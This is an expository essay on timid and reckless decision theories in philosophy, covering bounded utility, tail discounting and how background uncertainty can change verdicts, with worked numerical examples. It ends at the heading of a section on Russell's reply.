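# Timid decision theories and their sensitivity to background uncertainty

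## What makes a decision theory timid

A decision theory is timid if, for some good result, no finite improvement in that result, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The best-known examples are theories that put an upper limit on utility. Timidity interests philosophers largely because its main rival, recklessness, also looks bad, and because a timid ranking of options can depend on outcomes that the person choosing cannot affect.

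Beckstead and Thomas (2023) introduce the problem with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket from God, good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and death that night otherwise. The trade looks excellent, so the dying person takes it. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², about 0.998, and keeps making offers that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹. Predictably, its owner dies that night. Every trade seemed an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

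Each ticket is a simple prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A prospect's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If value is proportional to years of happy life, each trade multiplies expected value by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, so a person who ranks prospects by expected value accepts all 50,000 trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory assigns each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted sum of these utilities. This is more flexible than ranking by expected value because utility may rise more slowly than value.

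### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas define timidity relative to a kind of payoff, such as years of life or lives saved. A theory is timid if, however strict the standard for calling two probabilities close, there are a finite payoff *x* and two close, positive probabilities *p* > *q* such that *x* with probability *p* is no worse than *y* with probability *q*, for every finite payoff *y*. This is a demanding condition. It requires a case where no finite payoff, however large, makes it better to accept a probability that is lower by a tenth of a percent, and also a case where the difference is only a millionth of a percent.

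A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff *x* and any positive probability *p*, there is a finite payoff *y* such that *y* with probability *p* is better than *x* for sure. A reckless agent would give up a guaranteed hundred years of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number of happy years.

If a theory is not timid, then on at least one standard of closeness, some larger finite payoff can always make up for a slight cut in probability, whatever the original payoff. Suppose we start with *x* for sure, then cut the probability slightly and raise the payoff until the new prospect is better than the old one. We can repeat this until the probability has come down to some tiny target *p*. If betterness is transitive, so that *A* is better than *C* whenever *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then the last prospect, a huge payoff with probability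 *p*, is better than *x* for sure. Since this works for any *x* and *p*, the theory is reckless.

A finite number of cuts is always enough, because Beckstead and Thomas assume that the numbers close to any given probability fill an open interval around it. Without this assumption, the cuts might have to get smaller and smaller, so that the probability fell towards some level *p*₀ but never got past it. The open interval around *p*₀ prevents this, since once the probability is near enough to *p*₀, one slight cut lowers it to *p*₀ and another takes it below.

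So every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, and both Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, and Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, assume that betterness is transitive. (These two authors write "fanaticism" for what is nearly the same property as recklessness.)

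An agent also cannot avoid the result by refusing to rank the prospects. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) recommends a view for people who dislike recklessness, which permits them to have no preference between some sure things and some long shots. This view may well be attractive, but an agent with such gaps, whose ranking is transitive and not reckless, still counts as timid. Timidity requires only that *x* be "no worse", and a prospect is no worse than one with which it is incomparable.

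### Ceilings on value and on utility

The most natural way for a decision theory to be timid is to cap the value of payoffs. If 100,000 happy years are almost as good as any number of years could be, a million years are barely better, so they do not justify even a small extra risk of dying tonight.

An agent who ranks by expected value is timid if and only if the value of payoffs has an upper limit. Without a limit, some payoff is always worth more than 1/*p* times as much as *x*, so a chance *p* of that payoff beats *x* for sure. With a limit, for any two probabilities *p* > *q*, however close, some payoff is worth more than *q*/*p* of the limit. A chance *p* of that payoff beats a chance *q* of any payoff, however large.

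The same reasoning applies to expected utility. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *y* happy years have utility *y*/(*y* + 100), a number that climbs towards 1 and never reaches it. The devil's first few tickets then look like this:

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
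| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 99.8 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 997 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 9,960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 99,501 | 0.99402 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 994,015 | 0.99392 |

This agent stops after the fifth trade. No larger payoff would persuade it to make the sixth, because even a payoff with the maximum utility of 1 would have an expected utility of only 0.994015 at the sixth ticket's probability, and the fifth ticket already has an expected utility of 0.994016.

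One possible reason for a ceiling on utility is that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Some philosophers find this believable for extra years in a single life, though Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even there. It is harder to believe for benefits to more and more people. On the usual utilitarian view, improving *n* lives by a given amount is *n* times as good as improving one, so there is no limit. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes the related drawback that, if utility is bounded, an additional happy life can't always have the same positive value, however many others there would be anyway.

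The other answer leaves value unlimited and appeals to risk aversion. A risk-averse person would rather save ten lives for sure than take even odds of saving nine or eleven. Expected utility theory represents this by letting each further unit of payoff add less utility than the one before. Ordinary risk aversion does not make an agent timid, though. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the agent is risk-averse at every scale, but a one-in-a-million chance still beats a sure thing once it offers more than 10¹² times as many lives. An agent is timid only if the extra utility shrinks so fast that the total never passes some fixed number.

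Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this is with a coin toss. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra happy years would bring an agent very close to the ceiling. Option *A* gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option *B* gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the agent is close enough to the ceiling, *A* is better, because the extra second of misery lowers utility more than the additional seventy orders of magnitude of happiness can raise it. Heads and tails are equally likely, so a reasonable suspicion of long shots cannot explain this ranking.

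A theory can allow for caution without being timid. One example is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Beckstead and Thomas consider the best-defended alternative to expected utility. It separates an agent's attitude to risk from the utility function *u*. A risk function *r*, which increases from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, transforms the probabilities, and a cautious agent's *r* puts extra weight on a prospect's worse outcomes. If getting nothing has utility zero, then getting *y* with probability *p* is worth *r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*). However cautious the agent is, *r*(*p*) is positive whenever *p* is, and it does not depend on *y*. So if *u* has no upper bound, then for any sure thing, some *y* makes the gamble worth more. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², for example, a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in 10¹², so the gamble needs a larger payoff to beat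 the sure thing.

Buchak's theory is therefore reckless if its utility function is unbounded. An upper bound on utility would make it timid, but her utility function measures how good outcomes are, while *r* represents attitudes to risk, so the bound would again be a claim about value.

### Discounting the tails

A decision theory can also limit the influence of small probabilities, rather than the value of large payoffs. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and philosophers now call this idea Nicolausian discounting.

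The simplest form of the idea, in which the agent ignores every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, fails because its verdicts depend on how finely outcomes are described. An even chance of ten happy years can be described as one outcome with probability 1/2, or as an enormous number of slightly different ten-year lives, each with a minute probability. Under the second description, the agent would ignore all of them. The theory therefore needs a way to tell harmless small probabilities from troublesome ones, and *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any such method leads either to cyclic preferences or to reckless-looking verdicts as bad as the orthodox ones.

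Beckstead and Thomas construct a more defensible version, tail discounting, which uses a small probability threshold ε. A payoff is in the right tail of a prospect if the chance of doing at least that well is less than ε, and in the left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is less than ε. All other payoffs are normal. One prospect is better than another if it has the higher expected value conditional on a normal payoff, and the tails only break ties. Because the tails depend on how good the outcomes are, splitting one outcome into many similar ones no longer matters.

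Tail discounting is timid, but it does little to keep an agent out of long-shot bets. If ε is 0.00001 and value is proportional to years of life, the agent accepts the devil's first 11,507 trades, by which point the ticket has about one chance in 100,000 of working, and refuses the next one however large the payoff. Close to the threshold, probability matters infinitely more than payoff. A chance just below ε of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above ε of creating one such life, even if the two chances differ by trillionths of a percent.

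### Why anyone would want to be timid

The simplest motive for timidity is that recklessness seems absurd. Tarsney imagines a choice between a hundred years of excellent life and a gamble that offers a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life and otherwise brings instant death. Tarsney expects most people to judge the sure thing more rational, no matter what the better life contained.

It is unclear how much that intuition proves. Wilkinson cites evidence that people handle small probabilities badly, including an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. If people intuitively treat a 1 percent chance as zero, their intuitions probably aren't a reliable guide to a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. The more troubling objection to recklessness is that it conflicts with principles that don't depend on how large or small the numbers feel.

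The main principle is stochastic dominance, on which a prospect is better than any prospect it dominates. One prospect dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose a rescuer tosses a fair coin. Plan *A* saves ten people on heads and four on tails, while plan *B* saves five on heads and ten on tails.

| Chance of saving | Plan *A* | Plan *B* |
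|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | 1 | 1 |
| at least 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at least 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*B* dominates *A*, even though *A* would do better on heads, because only the probabilities of the outcomes count, not which side of the coin brings them. The principle is about as uncontroversial as anything in decision theory. Russell (2021) observes, in a working-paper version of *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, that Buchak and John Quiggin accept it even though they reject other parts of expected utility theory.

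Dominance can also settle comparisons that expected value cannot. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units of value for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A second gamble with the same probabilities and prizes of 1, 3, 7 and so on also has infinite expected value, but the first gamble dominates it because each prize is 1 unit larger.

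Beckstead and Thomas show that something like the St Petersburg gamble arises from recklessness alone, without any assumption about expected utility. Take any payoff *x*₀. By recklessness, there is a finite payoff *x*₁ such that a 1/2 chance of *x*₁ is better than *x*₀ for sure. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some *x*₂ is better than *x*₁ for sure, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of some *x*ₙ is better than *x*ₙ₋₁ for sure. (For someone who maximises expected years of life, the series could begin 1, 3, 13, 105.) Let *G* be the gamble that gives a 1/2ⁿ chance of *x*ₙ for every *n* from 1 upwards.

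*G* is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of *x*ₙ and nothing otherwise, by dominance. That gamble is better than getting *x*ₙ₋₁ for sure, by construction. This holds for every *n*, so *G* is better than each of its possible outcomes.

It is hard to make sense of such a ranking. A prospect that is better than every possible outcome of another prospect ought to be better than that prospect, and by this rule *G* would be better than itself. The same problem arises with two independent copies of *G*. Whatever the outcome of the second copy, its owner would prefer to swap that outcome for the first copy, not yet played, even though the first copy is no better than the second. A reckless theory has to give up either this rule or dominance, at least where gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes.

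The timid theories above avoid the problem. Expected utility with a ceiling avoids it because the utility of a gamble is then a finite, weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and an average cannot be higher than all the values being averaged.

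## How unaffected outcomes can change a timid theory's verdict

A ceiling on utility keeps the expected utility of the St Petersburg gamble finite, but it also makes the value of an extra benefit depend on how close the world already is to the ceiling. How close it is depends mostly on things outside anyone's control, such as past events and distant galaxies. The background of a choice is everything of value that the choice does not affect, and under a timid theory it can determine which option is better.

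### A known background

Suppose value is the number of good lives that ever exist, and *n* lives have utility *n*/(*n* + 1 million). A planner can create one million lives for sure, or take a gamble with a 50 percent chance of creating ten million and creating none otherwise. If there are no other lives, the sure thing has utility 0.5 and the gamble has expected utility 0.5 × 10/11, or about 0.455, so the sure thing is better.

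Now suppose that nine million people live on a planet that neither option affects. The sure thing brings the total to ten million, with utility 0.909. The gamble leads to either nineteen million or nine million, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.925. The gamble is now better, even though both options have the same effects as before. If nobody else existed, failure would leave the world at the bottom of the utility curve, where each life adds the most. The nine million people put both options on a flatter part of the curve, where failure reduces utility by much less.

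The principle of Background Independence rules out such reversals. As defined in Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, it requires that if one prospect is at least as good as another, adding the same known outcome to both leaves it at least as good. Wilkinson presents violations as a new form of the Egyptology objection, which the philosophers Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit raised against average utilitarianism in the early 1980s. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so whether it is better to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The Egyptians can affect the planner's comparisons only when there is risk, because the planner's theory ranks sure outcomes by their total number of lives, and no background can change that order.

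If value itself has a ceiling, the problem also affects benefits that are certain. A world near the ceiling has little room for improvement, so any further benefit is trivial. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

Not every timid theory violates Background Independence. Tail discounting satisfies it if value is the number of lives, because adding a fixed number to every outcome leaves the same outcomes in the tails and raises both expected values equally. Some capped utility functions also satisfy it. If *n* million lives have utility 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, each additional million background lives halves every difference in utility, which changes no ranking. However, that function has no lower bound, so an agent who extends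 it to bad outcomes is reckless about them and considers a tiny chance of enough bad lives worse than any given sure loss.

### The galaxy argument

Another argument from Beckstead and Thomas applies to every timid theory. Suppose we can create good lives in our own galaxy but cannot affect any other. Whatever the situation elsewhere, a tiny probability of creating some lives seems obviously worse than a trillion times greater probability of creating a trillion times more lives. A timid theory has to deny this in some cases.

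Suppose option *X* creates *N* lives with probability *p*. Option *Y* creates *n* lives with a far smaller probability *q*, and only in circumstances where *X* would fail. In a distant galaxy, *n* lives exist in exactly the circumstances where *X* would succeed, whether or not anyone chooses *X*. In a talk, Thomas gives a version of his and Beckstead's example with a cosmic coin toss at the beginning of the universe and a very small chance that the coin lands on its edge.

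| Lives | Heads (*p*) | Edge (*q*) | Tails (1 − *p* − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far away, whatever we choose | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| Created by *X* | *N* | 0 | 0 |
| Created by *Y* | 0 | *n* | 0 |
| Total with *X* | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |
| Total with *Y* | *n* | *n* | 0 |

The choice between the two totals has the same form as one of the devil's trades. *Y* leads to *n* lives with probability *p* + *q*, and *X* leads to *n* + *N* lives with the slightly lower probability *p*. So for some values of *n*, *p* and *q*, no finite *N* makes *X* better than *Y* on a timid theory, even if we require *q* to be less than a trillionth of *p*.

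Suppose the planner's utility function applies, *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.0009 and *n* is two billion. The total with *Y* has expected utility 0.9009 × 0.9995, or about 0.9004. The total with *X* has expected utility below 0.9, because any number of lives has a utility below 1. So *Y* is better however large *N* is, even though *X* is a thousand times more likely to succeed.

This happens because *X* succeeds only when the distant galaxy already contains two billion lives. Utility is then 0.9995 without our help, so success can add at most 0.0005, and a 90 percent chance of success adds at most about 0.00045 in expected utility. *Y* succeeds only when the distant galaxy is empty, so it has a 0.0009 probability of adding almost a full unit, which is about twice as much in expectation. A larger gap between the probabilities requires a larger distant population. With this utility function, *Y* beats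 *X* for every *N* whenever *n* is at least *p*/*q* million, so if *X* is a trillion times more likely to succeed, 10¹⁸ distant lives are enough.

Tail discounting has the same problem, even though it satisfies Background Independence. Let the threshold be 0.00001, *p* be 0.0000099 and *q* be 0.0000002. With *Y*, the chance of *n* lives is just above the threshold, so those lives count. With *X*, every life is in the right tail and can only break ties, so *Y* is better. If the distant galaxy were certainly empty, the lives that either option creates would all be in the tail, and the tie-break would make *X* better.

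None of this violates stochastic dominance over whole outcomes. *X* dominates *Y* if we count only the lives the options create, because *X* has a far greater chance of reaching any number up to *n* and the only chance of exceeding *n*. But *X* does not dominate *Y* if we count all lives. In the two-billion case, the chance of at least *n* lives in total is 0.9 with *X* and 0.9009 with *Y*. Expected utility with a ceiling never ranks a dominated total prospect above the one that dominates it, because more lives always have more utility.

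The principle that fails is a local one: if one option's local prospect dominates another's, it is the better option, whatever the background. Beckstead and Thomas do not rely on separability, the more general principle that no shared background prospect ever changes a ranking. They allow that modest violations of it may be acceptable, but object to how dramatic these are.

### How natural is the correlation?

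The reversal requires a connection between the success of *X* and the existence of the distant lives. Suppose instead that the two billion distant lives exist with probability 0.9, independently of the coin. For any given number of distant lives, the total with *X* dominates the total with *Y*, because adding a constant to both prospects preserves dominance. Independence means that learning how *X* or *Y* turned out would not change the probabilities of the different distant populations, so averaging over those populations preserves dominance too. If *N* is two trillion, *X* now has expected utility of about 0.990 and *Y* about 0.900. (Independent uncertainty can still affect rankings where neither option dominates the other locally.)

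Even with correlation, *X* would be safe if it did at least as well as *Y* however the coin landed. Adding the same distant lives to both options in each column of the table could not change that. *X* is vulnerable only because *Y* does better when the coin lands on its edge.

This kind of correlation is probably rare in everyday choices. Wilkinson notes in the later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the effects of present-day actions are typically uncorrelated with what happened in ancient Egypt. Correlation is easier to find when an option's success depends on some general fact about the universe. One of Wilkinson's examples is research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might sustain blissful minds indefinitely if the universe has the right structure. If it does, distant civilisations may well have discovered the same method, so the research would succeed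 mainly in universes that already contain a great deal of value.

But the most extreme reversals need a nearly perfect correlation. In the two-billion case, if there were even one chance in a thousand that *X* would succeed while the distant galaxy was empty, a large enough *N* would make *X* better again. Looser correlations can still lead to reversals, but only where *X*'s advantage in probability is smaller.

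In Beckstead and Thomas's second case, Lingering Doubt, the background is the past. Life in Utopia is extremely good, and reasonably well-documented history suggests that it always was. But historians cannot quite rule out conspiracy theories, such as that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide past horrors. The first option would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. The second would give similar benefits to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theories are true. If utility has a ceiling, the second option may be better, because the world is already near the ceiling unless the past was bad.

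This effect can be large. Suppose the past was worth ten billion good lives with probability 0.999 and one million with probability 0.001. The first option adds the equivalent of a million lives if the past was good, and the second adds a thousand if it was bad. The first therefore adds 999,000 lives in expectation and the second adds one, but the second adds about 25 times as much expected utility under the planner's utility function. Beckstead and Thomas think that benefiting everyone alive would be a weighty consideration even though the history might be false.

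This case depends on correlation too, since the first option would win if it worked under either version of history. Policies that help only if the past was bad, such as compensation for the descendants of victims, are easy to think of, but it is harder to imagine a policy that benefits everyone alive only if the past was good.

### Better for no one and worse for someone

Because a timid theory's verdicts depend on the background, they can also conflict with the interests of the people a choice affects. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) considers a theory that ranks outcomes by total well-being and prospects by the expectation of a bounded function of that total. In one of her examples, the choice affects only one person, Alice.

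Suppose a fair coin determines the well-being of a million other people. Each has a well-being of 1 on heads and 0, a neutral life, on tails. Safe gives Alice a well-being of 1 either way, while Risky gives her 1.2 on heads and 0.9 on tails. We can use the same utility function as before, with total well-being in place of the number of lives.

If Alice were the only person, Risky would be better, because the utility curve is almost straight for such small totals and a possible gain of 0.2 outweighs an equally likely loss of 0.1. When the other people are included, a little extra well-being adds only about a quarter as much utility on heads as on tails. The gain of 0.2 then counts for about half as much as the loss of 0.1, so Safe is better overall. But Safe is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else. The theory therefore violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better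 overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone.

Kosonen proves that no account of how Alice should treat risk avoids this if utility is bounded both above and below, and the proof doesn't need any correlation. Suppose Alice can accept or decline a gamble with even odds of gaining or losing some fixed amount of well-being. If accepting were at least as good overall whatever the background total, each equal step up in the total would have to add at least as much utility as the step before, so utility would be unbounded above. If declining were at least as good whatever the total, the same reasoning in the other direction implies that utility would be unbounded below. So accepting is better overall against some backgrounds and declining is better against others. Whether the gamble is good for Alice doesn't depend on how the others are doing, so against some backgrounds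 the overall ranking goes against her interests.

The underlying source of this conflict is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If expected utility theory applies both to what is better for each person and to what is better overall, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone has equal weight and there is no limit to how many people might exist, that sum has no upper bound.

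Kosonen points out that utilitarians often appeal to Ex Ante Pareto when they argue against egalitarian views, so giving it up is awkward for them. But her result does not favour discounting small probabilities over capping utility, because discounting also violates the principle.

### Ignoring the background

A defender of timidity who wants to keep distant value from affecting the calculation would need to give it almost no weight. The defender might argue that some goods cannot exist in remote places, or matter less there. But a partial discount achieves little, since two trillion distant lives that each count for a thousandth have the same effect as two billion at full weight.

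One common proposal counts only value in the agent's causal future, meaning the parts of the universe that the agent's actions could in principle influence. But many things in that region will turn out the same whichever option the agent takes. Beckstead and Thomas reply that distance only makes their argument more vivid, because it is also strange for a ranking to depend so heavily on unaffected payoffs nearby. They also think that some kinds of value, such as that of the best kinds of lives, can exist far away and should not count for less because of the distance.

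A more thorough way to remove the background is to evaluate the difference an agent makes. The agent subtracts what would have happened anyway from each outcome and applies the capped utility function to the remainder. The subtraction removes the distant galaxy, so *X* is better than *Y*, and no known background can affect the ranking.

But this leads to violations of stochastic dominance over whole outcomes. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues 2022) shows this with another coin toss. If we read the paper's units as hundreds of thousands of lives, the totals are as follows, where *x* is a positive number of extra lives.

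| Total lives | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 million | 0 |
| Option *A* | 2 million | 1 million |
| Option *B* | 1 million | 2 million + *x* |

*B* dominates *A*, because they have the same chances of reaching one million and two million lives, and only *B* has a chance of more. But *A* makes a difference of one million lives whether the coin lands heads or tails, which has utility 0.5. *B* makes no difference on heads and a difference of 2 million + *x* on tails, so its expected utility is always below 0.5. An agent who caps the utility of the difference made therefore chooses *A* however large *x* is, even if it is 10⁸⁰. Greaves and colleagues make their point about risk-averse agents in general, some of whom would choose *A* only if *x* were small.

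Groups of such agents can foreseeably do badly. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe intervention and a risky one. If both choose the risky one, exactly one of them will succeed. Suppose each safe intervention saves a million lives, and each risky one has an even chance of saving a billion or none. Under the planner's utility function, the safe intervention has an expected utility of 0.5 and the risky one 0.4995, so each person prefers the safe one. Together they save two million lives, although they would have been certain to save a billion if both had chosen the risky intervention.

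Rio and Renzo could avoid this by evaluating the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only these two rather than all agents, and suspect that this reasoning leads back to caring about the world as a whole.

The difference an agent makes also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Greaves and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that "doing nothing" is a clear enough baseline. An agent could instead compare each pair of options directly, but Greaves and colleagues note that for a risk-averse agent this leads to cycles, in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

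Greaves and colleagues argue that risk-averse preferences about the difference one makes are not purely benevolent, since a benevolent person wants the world to be better. They accept that someone might reasonably care about making a difference because it would make their life more meaningful. Their argument is a serious problem for the reply, because the dispute over timidity is about which prospects are better, and a desire for a meaningful life has no obvious bearing on that.

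## How uncertainty about unaffected outcomes changes the verdict

The galaxy argument depends on a correlation between what an option achieves and how many lives exist elsewhere. Uncertainty that is independent of the choice can also change a ranking. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that enough background uncertainty can make an option with higher expected value stochastically dominate a safer option that it would not otherwise dominate.

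### How a gamble comes to dominate

Suppose an agent can choose between one unit of value for sure and a 1 percent chance of 200 units. The gamble has twice the expected value, but neither option dominates the other, because the sure option is more likely to yield at least one unit and only the gamble can yield more.

Now suppose the background is uncertain, independent of the gamble's success, and follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak and falls away at a constant proportional rate on both sides. Its density is proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*ρ*), where *ρ* measures its spread. The centre makes no difference, so we can set it to zero. Negative totals then represent worlds that contain more bad than good. The chance that the total reaches a given level is as follows.

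| Scale of background | Level | Chance with the sure unit | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2,000 | 0.932400 | 0.932455 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.500500 | 0.500906 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.067735 | 0.067817 |
| 10 | −20 | 0.938772 | 0.933009 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.547581 | 0.505000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.074784 | 0.076991 |

At scale 1,000 the gamble has the better chance at every level, including those not in the table, so it dominates. At scale 10 the sure unit does better at low levels and the gamble at high ones, so neither dominates.

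For any level *x*, the sure unit is enough to reach *x* if the background falls short by no more than 1. The gamble is enough if it succeeds and the background falls short by no more than 200. So the gamble has the better chance of reaching *x* if a shortfall of up to 200 is more than 100 times as likely as a shortfall of up to 1.

If the background were spread evenly, the larger range would be 200 times as likely as the smaller one. A Laplace background thins out towards the left, which lowers this ratio, but at scale 1,000 it is still at least 181. At scale 10, the ratio is only about 10.5 in the left tail. A larger prize would hardly raise it, so at that scale a 1 percent chance of a prize, however large, does not dominate the sure unit. The gamble in the example starts to dominate at a scale of about 125.

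A normal distribution fails however wide it is, because its density falls at an ever faster proportional rate away from the centre. When *x* is far enough below the mean, a background that falls short of *x* almost certainly does so by less than 1, so the sure unit almost certainly makes up the shortfall. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the gamble falls behind about 8,000 units below the mean, and a wider distribution only moves that point further out. The background is that bad with probability below one in 10¹⁵, but to dominate, the gamble must do at least as well at every *x*.

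The gamble also fails to dominate if the background has a known worst value, because the sure unit then guarantees a total at least one unit above that value and the gamble does not.

Tarsney gives a general condition for dominance. It assumes that each option has finitely many possible payoffs, that the background is independent of both the choice and the payoff, and that the total is the sum of payoff and background. The first step is to compare the options' chances of reaching each payoff level, ignoring the background. The sure unit's chance is higher by 0.99 at levels between 0 and 1, an area of 0.99. The gamble's chance is higher by 0.01 between 1 and 200, an area of 1.99, so the ratio of the gamble's area to the sure unit's is about 2.01. The gamble dominates if this ratio exceeds the largest ratio between the background's densities at any two points no further apart than the range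 of payoffs. With a Laplace background and a range of 200, the largest density ratio is e^(200/*ρ*), or 1.22 when the scale *ρ* is 1,000.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees dominance only from a scale of about 287, although the gamble already dominates from about 125.

The difference between the two areas is the difference in expected value, so the option with higher expected value always has an area ratio above 1. Suppose the background has exponential tails, like a Laplace distribution, or heavier ones (more exactly, suppose its density's proportional rate of change is bounded). Then its density ratio is finite, and stretching the background brings that ratio as close to 1 as we like. So any option with higher expected value dominates once such a background is wide enough.

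Some gambles need a wider background than others before the option with higher expected value stochastically dominates. Tarsney considers a Laplace background that has a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre, and an option that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability *p*. The option has higher expected value than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.25, and it dominates if *p* is above about 0.2523. If the possible benefit is 2,000 lives instead, the option has higher expected value if *p* is above 0.00025 but dominates only if *p* is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. For any fixed background, there is a probability so small that no payoff at that probability could dominate a sure gain of one unit.

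### How uncertain we are about the background

Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe should have a background this wide, and gives three reasons. The first is that thinner tails would require confidence that none of our evidence could justify. An agent with a normal distribution, for example, must think that, among sufficiently extreme totals, one total is vastly more likely than another just one unit away.

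Tarsney's second reason is cosmological. The amount of value in the universe depends on how many galaxies there are, and nobody knows an upper limit on the size of a finite universe. Cosmologists have proposed a prior that treats all curvatures of a finite universe within a certain range as equally likely. Since a flatter universe is larger, this implies a density for its volume *V* proportional to *V*^(−5/3), which has much heavier tails than an exponential distribution. We cannot distinguish very small curvatures by observation, so the evidence leaves the tail almost unchanged. If average welfare might be positive or negative, total value has heavy tails in both directions.

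The third reason is that uncertainty about which distribution is right can itself produce heavy tails. A mixture of distributions inherits the tails of its heaviest-tailed component, so any positive credence in a heavy-tailed distribution makes the overall tails heavy.

This last argument establishes less than Tarsney needs. If an agent gives 99.9 percent credence to a narrow normal distribution and the rest to a wide Laplace distribution, their overall distribution has heavy tails but a narrow middle, and the 1 percent gamble would not dominate in that middle. The cosmological argument is stronger because it also suggests that the middle is wide. Tarsney takes a billion lives as a conservative width for the range containing the middle half of the probability. These arguments don't settle what to say if the universe is infinite, which Tarsney sets aside as a problem for expected value theory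 too.

If our uncertainty is this wide, every theory that respects stochastic dominance, including timid ones, must recommend many gambles that look like long shots. Tarsney estimates that a chance well above one in a billion of saving an astronomical number of lives dominates saving one life for sure. Wilkinson concludes that we gain little by rejecting recklessness, since dominance leads to reckless-looking verdicts anyway. But much smaller chances, such as one in 10³⁰, can still fall below the threshold for dominance, and timid and reckless theories can disagree about those gambles.

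### The Egyptology and Indology objections

Wilkinson bases two objections on the dominance result. If a theory is not reckless, then for some payoff *v* and some probability *ε*, it ranks no prize with probability *ε*, however large, above getting *v* for sure. But for any such pair, a gamble with a large enough prize dominates the sure payoff once the independent background is wide enough, such as a Laplace distribution with a scale of *v*/*ε*. A theory that respects dominance must therefore rank the gamble above the sure payoff with that background, even though it does not without the background.

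In Wilkinson's version of the Egyptology objection, which option is better depends on how uncertain the agent is about the value of life in ancient Egypt, even though neither option can affect that value. The objection applies to every theory that respects dominance and is not reckless. Wilkinson considers it less serious than the objection to theories that violate Background Independence. Under those theories, a *known* fact about Egypt can change the ranking.

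In the Indology objection, the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and which archaeologists understand less well than Egypt. The objection adds that, with enough research, the agent could learn exactly how much value the civilisation contained. If the agent's theory satisfies Background Independence, the gamble will not be better than the sure payoff once the agent knows the answer, whatever the answer is. Yet the agent must prefer the gamble now. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, because the agent already knows what they would conclude after the research.

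Tail discounting faces this objection. With a threshold of 2 percent, the 1 percent chance of 200 units is in the right tail, so the agent prefers one unit for sure. The agent has the same preference whenever it knows the background value, whatever that value is. But if the background is uncertain and follows an independent Laplace distribution with scale 1,000, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure unit and the agent prefers it, even though learning the actual background value would always reverse that preference.

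Expected utility theory with bounded utility escapes the Indology objection. The expected utility of an option is an average of its expected utilities given each possible background, so an option that is better overall must be better given at least one background. Suppose a total of *t* has utility *t*/(|*t*| + 100), which lies between −1 and 1. If the background is known to be 0, the sure unit has expected utility 0.0099 and the gamble 0.0067. If it is known to be 1,000 or −1,000, the gamble is better, because the utility curve is nearly straight there. So learning the background could support or reverse the agent's preference for the gamble, as one would expect of useful information. However, this theory violates Background Independence.

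### Russell's reply

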